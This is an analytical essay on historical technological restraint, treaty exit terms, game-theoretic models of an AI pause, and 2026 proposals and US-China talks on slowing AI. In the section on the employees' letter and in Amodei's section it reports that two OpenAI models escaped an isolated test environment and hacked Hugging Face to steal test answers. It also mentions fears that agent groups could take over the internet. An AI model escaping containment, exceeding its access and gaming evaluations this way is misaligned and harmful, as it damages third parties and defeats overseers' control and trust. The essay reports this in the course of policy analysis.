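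A list of abandoned technologies can overstate restraint, because giving up something useless takes little restraint. Suppose people considered 100 dangerous technologies and apparently held back from 70. If 60 of those 70 were never worth having, people resisted only 10 of the 40 tempting ones, or 25%. If work on three of those 10 continued in secret, the figure falls to 17.5%.

Maas points out that historians may instead undercount restraint, because technologies that nobody built leave few traces and are easily mistaken for ones that would never have worked. If people also gave up 20 tempting technologies without leaving a record, the success rate would rise from 17.5% to 45% (27 of 60). This rate is therefore very uncertain, and individual cases are more informative.

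| Case | Main reason for restraint | How tempting it was | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| American biological weapons | Low added value, fear of epidemics | Moderately, given nuclear weapons | Programme ended |
| Soviet biological weapons | A treaty without inspections | Strongly, for the programme's backers | Large secret violation |
| Recombinant DNA | Fear of accidents, professional norms | Strongly | Short pause, then safety rules |
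| Edited babies | Professional norms, then laws | Weakly so far | One known violator |
| Mirror life | Fear of catastrophe | Unclear, still years away | Untested |
| Geoengineering | Scientists' and activists' opposition | Weakly for any one country | Delayed, now weakening |
| Nuclear power | Public opposition, regulation | Strongly for some countries | Slowed, but not everywhere |
| Human challenge trials | Medical ethics, regulation | Strongly for society, weakly for companies | Rare |

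Nuclear power and recombinant DNA are the strongest cases by this test, because many people badly wanted both. Restraint on nuclear power lasted for decades, but regulators enforced it within each country. Restraint on recombinant DNA had no regulators behind it at first and lasted only months. The American renunciation of biological weapons partly passes the test, because the weapons worked and the military had spent 25 years on them, but the country could easily do without them. Scharre and Lamberth similarly find that military value matters most, although they think a weapon's horribleness can sometimes outweigh it.

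A clean record is also weak evidence of compliance when violations are hard to detect. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a state is cheating, and that cheating has a 5% chance of being detected each year. After 14 years without detection (roughly the time between the convention taking effect and the Soviet defection), the chance that the state is cheating would still be about 11%.

Advanced AI resembles the cases where restraint was hardest. Maas notes that governments and companies have given up technologies more easily when those technologies needed years of work before anyone could profit or belonged to a single institution. AI earns money at every stage and has many owners. AI Impacts adds that a second nuclear plant roughly doubles the risk from nuclear power, whereas a single AI system might endanger everyone. If so, a norm that stopped nearly all developers would not be enough.

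### Whether others followed

Nixon's decision helped produce a treaty that most countries joined, but the Soviet Union, the rival whose programme mattered most, expanded that programme while the United States was destroying its biological weapons. Giving them up carried little risk for the United States because its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. A country that gave up a technology it could not replace would be taking a much bigger risk.

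Unilateral halts to nuclear testing had mixed results. When Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests in 1985, the United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1987. He stopped them again in October 1991, and the United States followed a year later. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush also announced that he would withdraw most of America's short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev responded within days by announcing similar cuts. Neither side had inspectors to check the other's cuts. But the Cold War was ending and both governments already wanted those weapons in safer hands, so each announcement made it easier for the other side to act.

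A country that slows its own development can also slow others without persuading them. AI Impacts argues that innovation depends on a few clusters of skilled people and investors, which usually do not move abroad when regulation stifles them. After American nuclear construction stalled, France and later China kept building reactors, but used designs from before 1970. During the pandemic, Russia and China approved vaccines sooner than Western countries did, but their vaccines were less effective. A slowdown by the leading country is therefore more promising when its rivals depend on its discoveries, which is only partly true of China in AI.

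## How long a restraint lasts and how it ends

A government that limits a technology on its own can change its mind at any time, but governments that agree to limits usually settle in advance how long the limits last and how a member can leave.

### Terms, reviews and exits

A *fixed term* ends an agreement on a set date unless the members renew it. A *review* lets the members tighten, loosen or confirm the limits. A *withdrawal clause* lets one member leave, usually after a notice period that gives the others time to respond.

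| Agreement | Term | How a member can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years' notice, which ends the treaty for everyone |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, made indefinite in 1995 | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months' notice, citing extraordinary events |
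| US-Russian treaty on warheads (2002) | Until the end of 2012 | Three months' notice, no reason needed |
| New START (2010) | Ten years, plus up to five more | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Unlimited | One year's notice, after the first three years |

Having to cite extraordinary events makes leaving more awkward but does not prevent it, because the departing state decides for itself what counts.

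Some agreements have no exit clause. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a member of such an agreement can leave only if all the others consent, if the treaty's nature or its drafters' intentions imply a right to leave, or in a few special cases, such as a fundamental change in circumstances that nobody foresaw. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that this exception might apply to an AI treaty if a country outside it came close to building more advanced AI than its members had.

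### The American exit from the ABM Treaty

Under the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each remained largely undefended against the other's missiles, so neither needed more missiles to get through a defence. In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal. He said the treaty stopped the United States from developing protection against missiles launched by terrorists or "rogue" states.

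In *No Losers*, Perkovich points out that Russia was complying with the treaty at the time. He argues that when the military balance shifts, a side that no longer benefits from a treaty becomes interested in cheating or leaving. Russia has tended to cheat and the United States to leave. Leaving is better for the other side because it then knows what is happening and has time to prepare.

Arms control continued despite the exit. In May 2002, before the exit took effect, the two presidents signed a treaty to reduce their countries' deployed warheads. But the treaty was weak, because its limit applied only on December 31, 2012, the day it was due to expire. Russia also announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 agreement to give up land-based missiles with several warheads, which had never entered into force.

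The American withdrawal may have done further harm later. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented new nuclear weapons designed to evade missile defences and blamed the withdrawal. Perkovich expects China to cite American defences as a reason for its own build-up. Both countries had other reasons to modernise their forces, so it is hard to say how much the withdrawal contributed.

### The expiry of New START

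New START (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*) set a term of ten years and allowed an extension of no more than five. The two governments extended it by the full five years in February 2021, two days before the deadline. To keep the limits legally binding after February 2026, they would have needed a new agreement.

The treaty had partly stopped working by then. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the last missile and bomber totals the two sides exchanged date from September 2022. A month before the treaty expired, President Trump said "If it expires, it expires," according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump on New START* (2026). RFE/RL reported his administration's argument that a treaty with only one nuclear power no longer made sense.

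Nothing binding has replaced New START. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months while the United States and Russia discussed a successor. The two countries were not in dialogue when the six months ended, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents announced a dialogue, but it has no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

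Adding China makes a new treaty harder to design. The United States has about 3,700 warheads, Russia about 4,600 and China a little over 600, so equal limits would either force the United States and Russia to make huge cuts or allow China to build many more. Trump said Chinese officials had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons if China stopped building, according to the Arms Control Association.

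*The 700 Club* (Lewis, 2026) proposes a stopgap in which the presidents of the United States, Russia and China would each pledge to keep no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, New START's old limit, as long as the other two did the same. The latest figures are 659 for the United States and 540 for Russia (both from 2022) and roughly 492 for China, so none of them would have to make cuts. They can count each other's missiles and bombers by satellite well enough to make inspections unnecessary. The pledge would not limit warheads, so China could keep adding them, but it would give the three governments time to negotiate.

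Russia says it will keep to the old limits as long as the United States does. For now, fear of the other side's response helps restrain both countries, as the treaty used to. But without inspections or data exchanges, each government knows less about what the other is doing.

### When to lift limits on AI

States generally want bans on biological weapons to last forever, but under most proposals to limit AI, development would resume once it is safe, so someone has to decide when that is. Finke surveyed the exit terms of eight agreements, including those on battleships, nuclear weapons and the ozone layer. None specifies conditions for ending its limits once they have achieved their purpose.

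Finke considers an agreement between China and the members of NATO to cap the computing power used to train an AI system. The parties would raise the cap in steps as certain conditions were met. In rough order of importance, a good condition would reflect the real level of risk, respect each state's freedom to decide, be easy to verify and have worked before. The table gives Finke's ratings for how well each condition reflects risk and how easy it is to verify.

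| Condition for raising the cap | Reflects the real risk | Easy to verify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; the cap stays unless all agree to end it | Medium | High | It may outlast the danger |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Developers can prepare to race when it arrives |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | Members may dispute whether an exit is legitimate |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Safe weaker systems reveal little about stronger ones |
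| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | It needs unprecedented cooperation |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Nobody agrees on how to measure it |
| Criteria that a new body sets later | Not rated | Not rated | Members may reject the criteria |

Finke recommends combining several of these. The limits would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose criteria for relaxing them. The criteria would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If members could not agree on the criteria after five years, they could extend the limits for two more years or let them end.

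A member could also withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre build so far took about that long. If an outsider started building one, members would have time to leave the agreement and stay ahead. Finke would drop this clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

The plan sensibly avoids asking governments to define safe AI before they understand it. But a government that wants to resume development can reject every proposed criterion and wait for the limits to expire. The new organisation would have more influence if the limits continued until members accepted its criteria, although fewer governments would then sign.

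### Why a pause may become harder to keep

Five years may also be too long for an agreement to hold. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a leading country and a follower during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, the leader takes 18 months to complete this period at full speed.

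The follower starts six months behind. It does its own research and also learns from the leader. Learning from the leader accounts for 81% of its initial progress. As the gap closes, it has less left to learn, so it needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but computing power keeps doubling every six months. A follower that secretly resumed after a year would have four times as much computing power, which in the model doubles the speed of its own research. It would need only 8.6 months to catch up. If it waited two years, it would need 5.7 months, so the leader would have less than half the original time to discover the cheating and restart.

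Gan then asks when monitoring stops being worth its cost. A mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a race 1, and a secret advance 3.2 if nobody detects it in time. If the other country does detect it, it restarts and both are back in a race. To deter cheating, the chance of timely detection must be at least 32%, since 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. The less time there is, the more intensive the monitoring has to be. With Gan's numbers:

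**cost of monitoring to each country = 10.3 ÷ months available to respond**

Each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so it will not pay more than that.

| Months into the pause | Months available to respond | Cost of monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last at least 31.8 months, but if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. The agreement also could not start if the follower had as much computing power as the leader, because the follower would catch up in 4.4 months. If both countries committed to the same safety research, making the pause more valuable, the limit would be 25.5 months.

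Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The model also counts being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although in the main example the leader would still finish first after restarting. It leaves out the fact that monitoring exposes secrets, which would make an agreement harder to keep.

The date is less convincing than the underlying problem. If chips keep accumulating, a cheater can do more in a month late in a pause than in a month early on. Gan takes the growth of computing power as given, but with a limit on new data-centre capacity, like the one Continuations proposes, the time to respond to cheating would shrink more slowly.

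### How much a pause reduces the risk

Gan also calculates the chance of a catastrophe, such as losing control of AI, under two assumptions about what happens when the first country completes its takeoff. In one, the first country's success also ends the danger from the second country, for instance because the first uses its AI to intervene. In the other, the second country carries on and may still cause a catastrophe.

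| | First country's success ends all danger | Second country's danger continues |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Only the leader pauses, for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% | Not reported |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

Under the first assumption, a 12-month pause by the leader alone is almost as useful as a mutual pause of the same length. But a mutual pause can last longer, because a leader that paused alone for more than 12 months would lose its lead.

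Under the second assumption, even a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 79% risk, because the follower still has to go through its own takeoff and its safety research advances only half as fast as the leader's. If the follower's safety research were as productive as the leader's, a 12-month pause by the leader alone would leave a risk of 62% instead of 94%.

The first assumption is also an awkward basis for an agreement. If the winner removes the danger by shutting down or controlling its rival's AI programme, it does what the rival probably joined the race to prevent.

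These percentages depend on assumed inputs. The 18-month takeoff, the follower's lag and catch-up time, and the 75% risk from the leader's own full-speed development come from AI Futures Project's illustrative example. Gan chose the values for the growth of computing power and the follower's slower safety research. If takeoff took 36 months, a 24-month mutual pause would leave a 26% risk under the first assumption, instead of 7%.

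The risk figures also assume that both countries comply. Gan's bargaining example uses milder risks, 10% if both pause and 40% if both race. With risks closer to those in the table, racing is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheater get ahead than restart. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months, when safety research has made a race less deadly. After about ten months, monitoring becomes too expensive. So the model does not show that countries facing an 80% risk would keep the 12-month pause that reduces it to 27%.

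### Whether a pause stores up a sudden jump

Gan's formulas show how large the surge after a pause could be if computing power keeps growing and developers restart at full speed from the beginning of the takeoff period.

| Length of pause | Growth in computing power | Length of takeoff after the pause | Actual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18 months | – |
| 12 months | 4 times | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
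| 24 months | 16 times | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 64 times | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |

A two-year pause therefore delays the most advanced AI by only about one year, because 18 months of progress then takes only six and a half months. Gan still finds that longer pauses are safer, because safety researchers keep working and what they learn applies to every later system.

However, the model adds danger for each month a system is in use and for each step in capability, but not for taking the steps faster. It therefore leaves out the worry that society would have no time to adjust between steps.

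Members could make the jump less sudden by raising the cap gradually, as Finke suggests. Suppose that after a two-year pause, developers have 16 times the computing power the cap allows. If the cap then doubles every three months while their computing power keeps doubling every six, the cap catches up after two years. Lifting the cap on a single date is riskier, because developers who expect the limits to lapse can build data centres and plan training runs for the following day.

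### Permanent limits and collapse

Some temporary limits have become permanent, while others have ended or been replaced. Members of the NPT made it permanent when its initial 25-year term ended. The naval treaty ended on the earliest date its terms allowed, and biologists replaced their pause on recombinant DNA with safety rules within months.

One reason some agreements last longer than others is that they can lose a member and continue. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty survived North Korea's exit because the other members still wanted it, whereas an agreement between two countries ends when either leaves.

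How long an agreement lasts also depends on whether it continues or lapses when nobody acts. Suppose two governments review an agreement every five years. At each review, each government independently has a 70% chance of wanting to continue, a 20% chance of not caring enough to do anything and a 10% chance of wanting to leave. An open-ended agreement survives a review if neither government wants to leave, which has an 81% chance. A fixed-term agreement survives only if both actively renew it, which has a 49% chance. The chance of surviving three reviews is 53% for the open-ended agreement and 12% for the fixed-term one.

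An open-ended limit can outlast its purpose, especially if lifting it requires everyone's consent. A country that is behind in AI might withhold consent to keep its rivals from pulling ahead. Finke warns that some people may work to preserve the limits even after AI becomes safe to develop.

For an agreement between the United States and China, collapse looks like a greater danger than permanence. Both countries would keep their own chips and researchers, the rewards for resuming development would probably grow, and either could end the agreement by giving notice. Bostrom's fear of a permanent ban applies more to an agreement that put the world's AI chips under international control, because a government that wanted to resume development would have to get its chips back first.

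## Proposals to slow AI and what governments have agreed

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. It would put almost every large group of AI chips under international supervision. Others want milder measures. In July 2026 AI company employees signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed laws that would slow AI without stopping it. The forecasters at AI Futures Project have published an international plan and a separate set of rules for the United States.

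| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would go first | Who would enforce it | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs, groups of chips, some research | The United States and China | Both governments, through a joint council | Use existing AI, train small or specialised models |
| AI Futures Project's plans | When AI reaches dangerous levels of ability | Several countries, or the United States alone | Governments, with auditors inside companies | Sell access to existing models, do safety research |
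| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet | The United States, with other countries | Nobody yet | Everything they do now |
| Amodei's essays | Unsafe releases, and the use of new models to build better ones | AI companies, then democracies | The US government | Keep improving AI, but more slowly |

### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

Scher and colleagues want to postpone superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which they think could take decades. MIRI's *Summary* goes through the draft's fifteen articles. The main limits are:

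- **Training.** Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or use more than 10²³ on further training of an existing one. Runs above 10²² operations would need permission.
- **Chips.** Anyone with more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them at a monitored site. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory.
- **Research.** Members would restrict work on more efficient AI chips, on training spread across many sites, and on methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

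These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit. People could keep using it, but nobody could train another model on that scale.

At the chip speeds assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so one small unmonitored group could not realistically break the ban. But it would pass 10²² in 18 days, so inspectors could easily miss smaller runs that needed permission.

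The United States and China would govern the agreement through a council that decides unanimously. A technical body under the council would track chips, watch training runs and revise the limits as methods improve. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve any run that needed permission. Either country's inspectors could therefore block a fairly small training run in the other country.

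The draft's strongest part is verification, which combines chip tracking, short-notice inspections, protection for whistleblowers and each country's own intelligence work. A site would have to close if inspectors could not confirm what its chips were doing. Inspectors would also control the supply of new chips, so a cheater's computing power would not keep growing the way it does in Gan's model of a pause.

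Enforcement between the two founders is weaker. The council could respond to a violation by demanding tighter monitoring or calling for sanctions, but the accused country could presumably veto any finding against it. The draft also lets a member act on its own evidence, first with measures such as sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military strikes on sites developing superintelligence. Attacking a nuclear power in this way has the same problems as deterrence by sabotage. Resuming development would be a more believable response, but a member has to give 12 months' notice to withdraw. During that year it is supposed to help the others make sure it can't build superintelligence, but a government planning to build it would have little reason to help.

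The draft also has no member states. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist and that an agreement would have real drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, inspections could expose secrets, companies and financial markets would suffer, and people would go without some useful AI. They hope to have a text ready in case a crisis or a shift in public opinion changes governments' minds.

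### Starting with American companies

In AI 2040's "Plan A", the AI Futures Project's international proposal, countries coordinate before any of them adopts strict rules at home. In August 2026 the group suggested that the reverse order might work better in practice. The United States could regulate its own companies first and then try to extend the rules to other countries. Besides a temporary halt to training, it considers three kinds of rule:

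- Companies would use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for building better models.
- Companies could use AI in AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.
- Outside experts would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential disaster, and the government would require it to stay below, for instance, 1% a month.

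Safety research often makes AI more capable too, so an auditor would struggle to tell whether a company was using its 25% for safety. The group would therefore make companies publish nearly all the code and results from that work. If a company used the 25% to improve its models instead, its competitors could read the research.

Under the 1% limit, three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would together have about a 30% chance of causing disaster within a year. The group calls the limit "enormously high", but thinks companies might struggle to meet even that. It also worries that a government could use risk estimates to punish companies it dislikes. Rules on computing power are harder to abuse, but most of the delay they create comes early, while AI is still less dangerous.

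The American version does not include China. The group suggests that the United States tighten its risk limit if China adopts similar rules and relax it if China speeds up. This would give China a reason to hold back, but only if American officials could tell how fast Chinese companies were developing AI.

### The employees' letter

"Pacing the Frontier" was published on July 28, and by the next day more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

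The letter came after two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were trying to steal the answers to a test they were taking.

The signatories asked for ways to verify and enforce a slowdown because none exist yet. The agreement among rivals is striking, but a company that intends to keep racing gives up nothing by asking the government to develop monitoring tools. Still, almost any later agreement would need those tools, and governments could start funding them without deciding whether to slow down.

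### Amodei's plan to slow AI without stopping it

In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared the most powerful models to aircraft. He proposed that outside experts test the models and that the government be able to block dangerous ones. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he was also calling for slower development.

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its own successors, which researchers call *recursive self-improvement*. The second was that the Hugging Face incident showed that a group of AI agents could attack targets nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk, because current models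 are finally advanced enough for researchers to learn something useful from them.

His plan has three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with about the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of development, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, and the United States would keep its chip controls on China.

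In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law based on risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and slower development overall. Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks AI can be built safely, and he does not want to give up its benefits or let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

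The most specific part is the speed limit, which would legally require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Amodei says the 14-day wait could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

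How much a wait slows development depends on how long each model takes to build. If all work on the next model stopped during a 90-day wait, a company that takes 120 days to build a model would take 210 days instead, which is 57% of its earlier pace. The table gives the pace for other cases.

| Time to build each model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 96% | 86% | 80% |
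| 4 months | 90% | 67% | 57% |
| 1 month | 68% | 33% | 25% |

The real effect would be smaller, since engineers and older models would keep working. But a fixed wait slows development most when AI builds its successors quickly, which is what Amodei fears. The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule works the same way but is much stricter.

Verification inside companies is the best-developed part of Amodei's plan, because evaluators with an employee's access could notice a company using a new model too early. Enforcement depends on a law that Congress has not passed, and until it does, Anthropic can drop its own commitments at any time. The plan also has no detailed mechanism for including China.

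The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), calls Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". He objects to the company's strategy of leading the field to set an example, because it also encourages competitors to race toward superintelligence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but argues that competitors also copy the company's safety practices.

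### The case against a slowdown

President Trump opposes international rules on AI. At the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he promised to resist "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI, according to *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026). He did acknowledge that AI's risks need careful management, according to *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (IANS, 2026).

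Trump's administration accepts some limits. Over the summer it restricted several American models, and Anthropic had to suspend two of its own for several weeks. Trump seems to object mainly to rules that other countries would help write or that would make the United States lose its lead. In September he told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). If that is right, and the risk of disaster is low, the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma. The argument for racing is much weaker if the winner might lose control of its own AI.

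Opponents of a slowdown mainly fear that China would overtake the United States. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Two 90-day waits could use up a lead of that size if Chinese companies continued at full speed. The loss would probably be smaller, because a wait does not stop all work and Chinese companies would have less to copy. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answers that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can slow China in other ways. Amodei supports three bills that would tighten controls on chips.

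David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or shaping the rules to benefit itself. The suspicion is reasonable. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote in September that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could help it stay ahead, and large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones.

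Unlike Sacks, Karpf wants stronger public regulation, because he doesn't trust the industry to police itself. Amodei's plan would also restrict Anthropic, and the June version applied only to models above a set amount of computing power, which would spare most small companies. Amodei's motives are a good reason to let someone else write the details, but they do not show that a speed limit is a bad idea.

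Companies and investors have also committed a great deal of money expecting rapid progress. Karpf notes that Anthropic was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. In a slowdown, companies could still use new data centres to run existing models, so the centres would not become worthless. Under the AI Futures Project's 70% rule, companies would have to use most of their computing power that way. But investors who were counting on much better models would lose money, so they have good reason to lobby against any limit.

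Those investors have had little to fear from Congress so far. American AI legislation has largely stalled, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Democrats will control both houses from January and their leaders have called for a bill, but Trump could veto it.

### China's position

Chinese leaders talk about AI safety more readily than Trump does. At the White House in September, President Xi Jinping said that both countries should ensure AI development is "always under human control". The Chinese Communist Party's international department published the remarks, and ABC News quotes them. Xi made the same point in Shenzhen, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

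China has also welcomed the talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described a round of negotiations before the September summit as "candid, in-depth and constructive". A week later, China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

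None of these statements includes an offer to slow AI development. A country can keep AI under human control and still develop it as fast as possible, at least if it believes the two are compatible. Xi also urged the leaders in Shenzhen to keep technology development open. Openness would particularly benefit a country that cannot freely buy the best chips, and it is hard to reconcile with a treaty that restricts who may have those chips.

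China's position is therefore equally consistent with a trust dilemma and with a wish to catch up first. Its response to an American offer of mutual limits would reveal more about its intentions than further statements about human control.

### Countries outside the two leaders

The talks on AI are between the United States and China, and no other governments take part. Some of those governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledges AI's risks, but that does not mean they would accept rules written by two other countries. President Vladimir Putin was also in Shenzhen, where he called for unity and "a constructive agenda for cooperation", but his remarks do not commit Russia to anything on AI.

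An agreement could not leave these countries out for long. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They expect nearly all countries to join eventually because the two leaders have so much influence. Countries that joined could receive security and access to AI infrastructure, while those that refused could face sanctions.

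This may be too optimistic. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty despite pressure from the superpowers, and other countries would initially have no vote on MIRI's council. Amodei would involve democracies earlier, which would give allies more influence but make the plan look more like a coalition against China.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Their clearest agreements on AI came in September, when they set up a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

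*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' separate statements on the result. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called it the "AI Dialogue". The American name makes the talks sound more ambitious than they are, because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

| Outcome | Who announced it | What remains unclear |
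|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments, September | Whether the exchange planned for November took place |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments, September | Which incidents count, who runs it and what follows a warning |
| Exchange of methods for testing models | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, November | What each side will share |
| Humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent, November | What "involved" means and how anyone would check |

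The dialogue's next exchange was due in November but had not taken place by November 17, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen two days later. Either government could describe that discussion as the exchange, but it is unclear whether officials held a separate session.

The incident channel could be useful even if neither country slows down. If an American AI system escaped and attacked Chinese computers, as OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, American officials could quickly explain that they had not ordered the attack. But the governments have not made clear what would count as a serious incident (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). A government might also hesitate to report an accident that revealed how capable its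 AI was.

The evidence for the military understanding is mainly Bessent's account. After returning from Shenzhen, he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than the understanding Xi reached with President Biden in 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how it would work. "Involved" could mean that a soldier approves every target or, arguably, only that a soldier switches on a weapon that then selects its own targets. Outsiders would also find it very hard to tell which of these an army was doing.

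None of these measures limits how fast either country develops AI. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down. When Trump agreed to the incident channel, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The talks include the two countries that matter most, but they have not yet agreed on any limit to verify or enforce.

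Modest agreements can still lead to larger ones. Some people have compared the incident channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the superpowers agreed on in June 1963. The hotline limited no weapons, but they signed the partial nuclear test ban less than two months later. By then they had been negotiating a test ban for years and had come close to nuclear war over Cuba. American and Chinese officials have no comparable draft agreement on AI.

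MIRI's suggested path to a treaty gives a rough measure of the two governments' progress. It begins with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, while each country starts tracking its own chips. The countries then set up secure channels between senior officials, tell each other about their most powerful systems and give notice of major training runs. They negotiate limits only after taking these steps. The incident channel resembles one of them, but Washington and Beijing have announced no plan to notify each other of large training runs.
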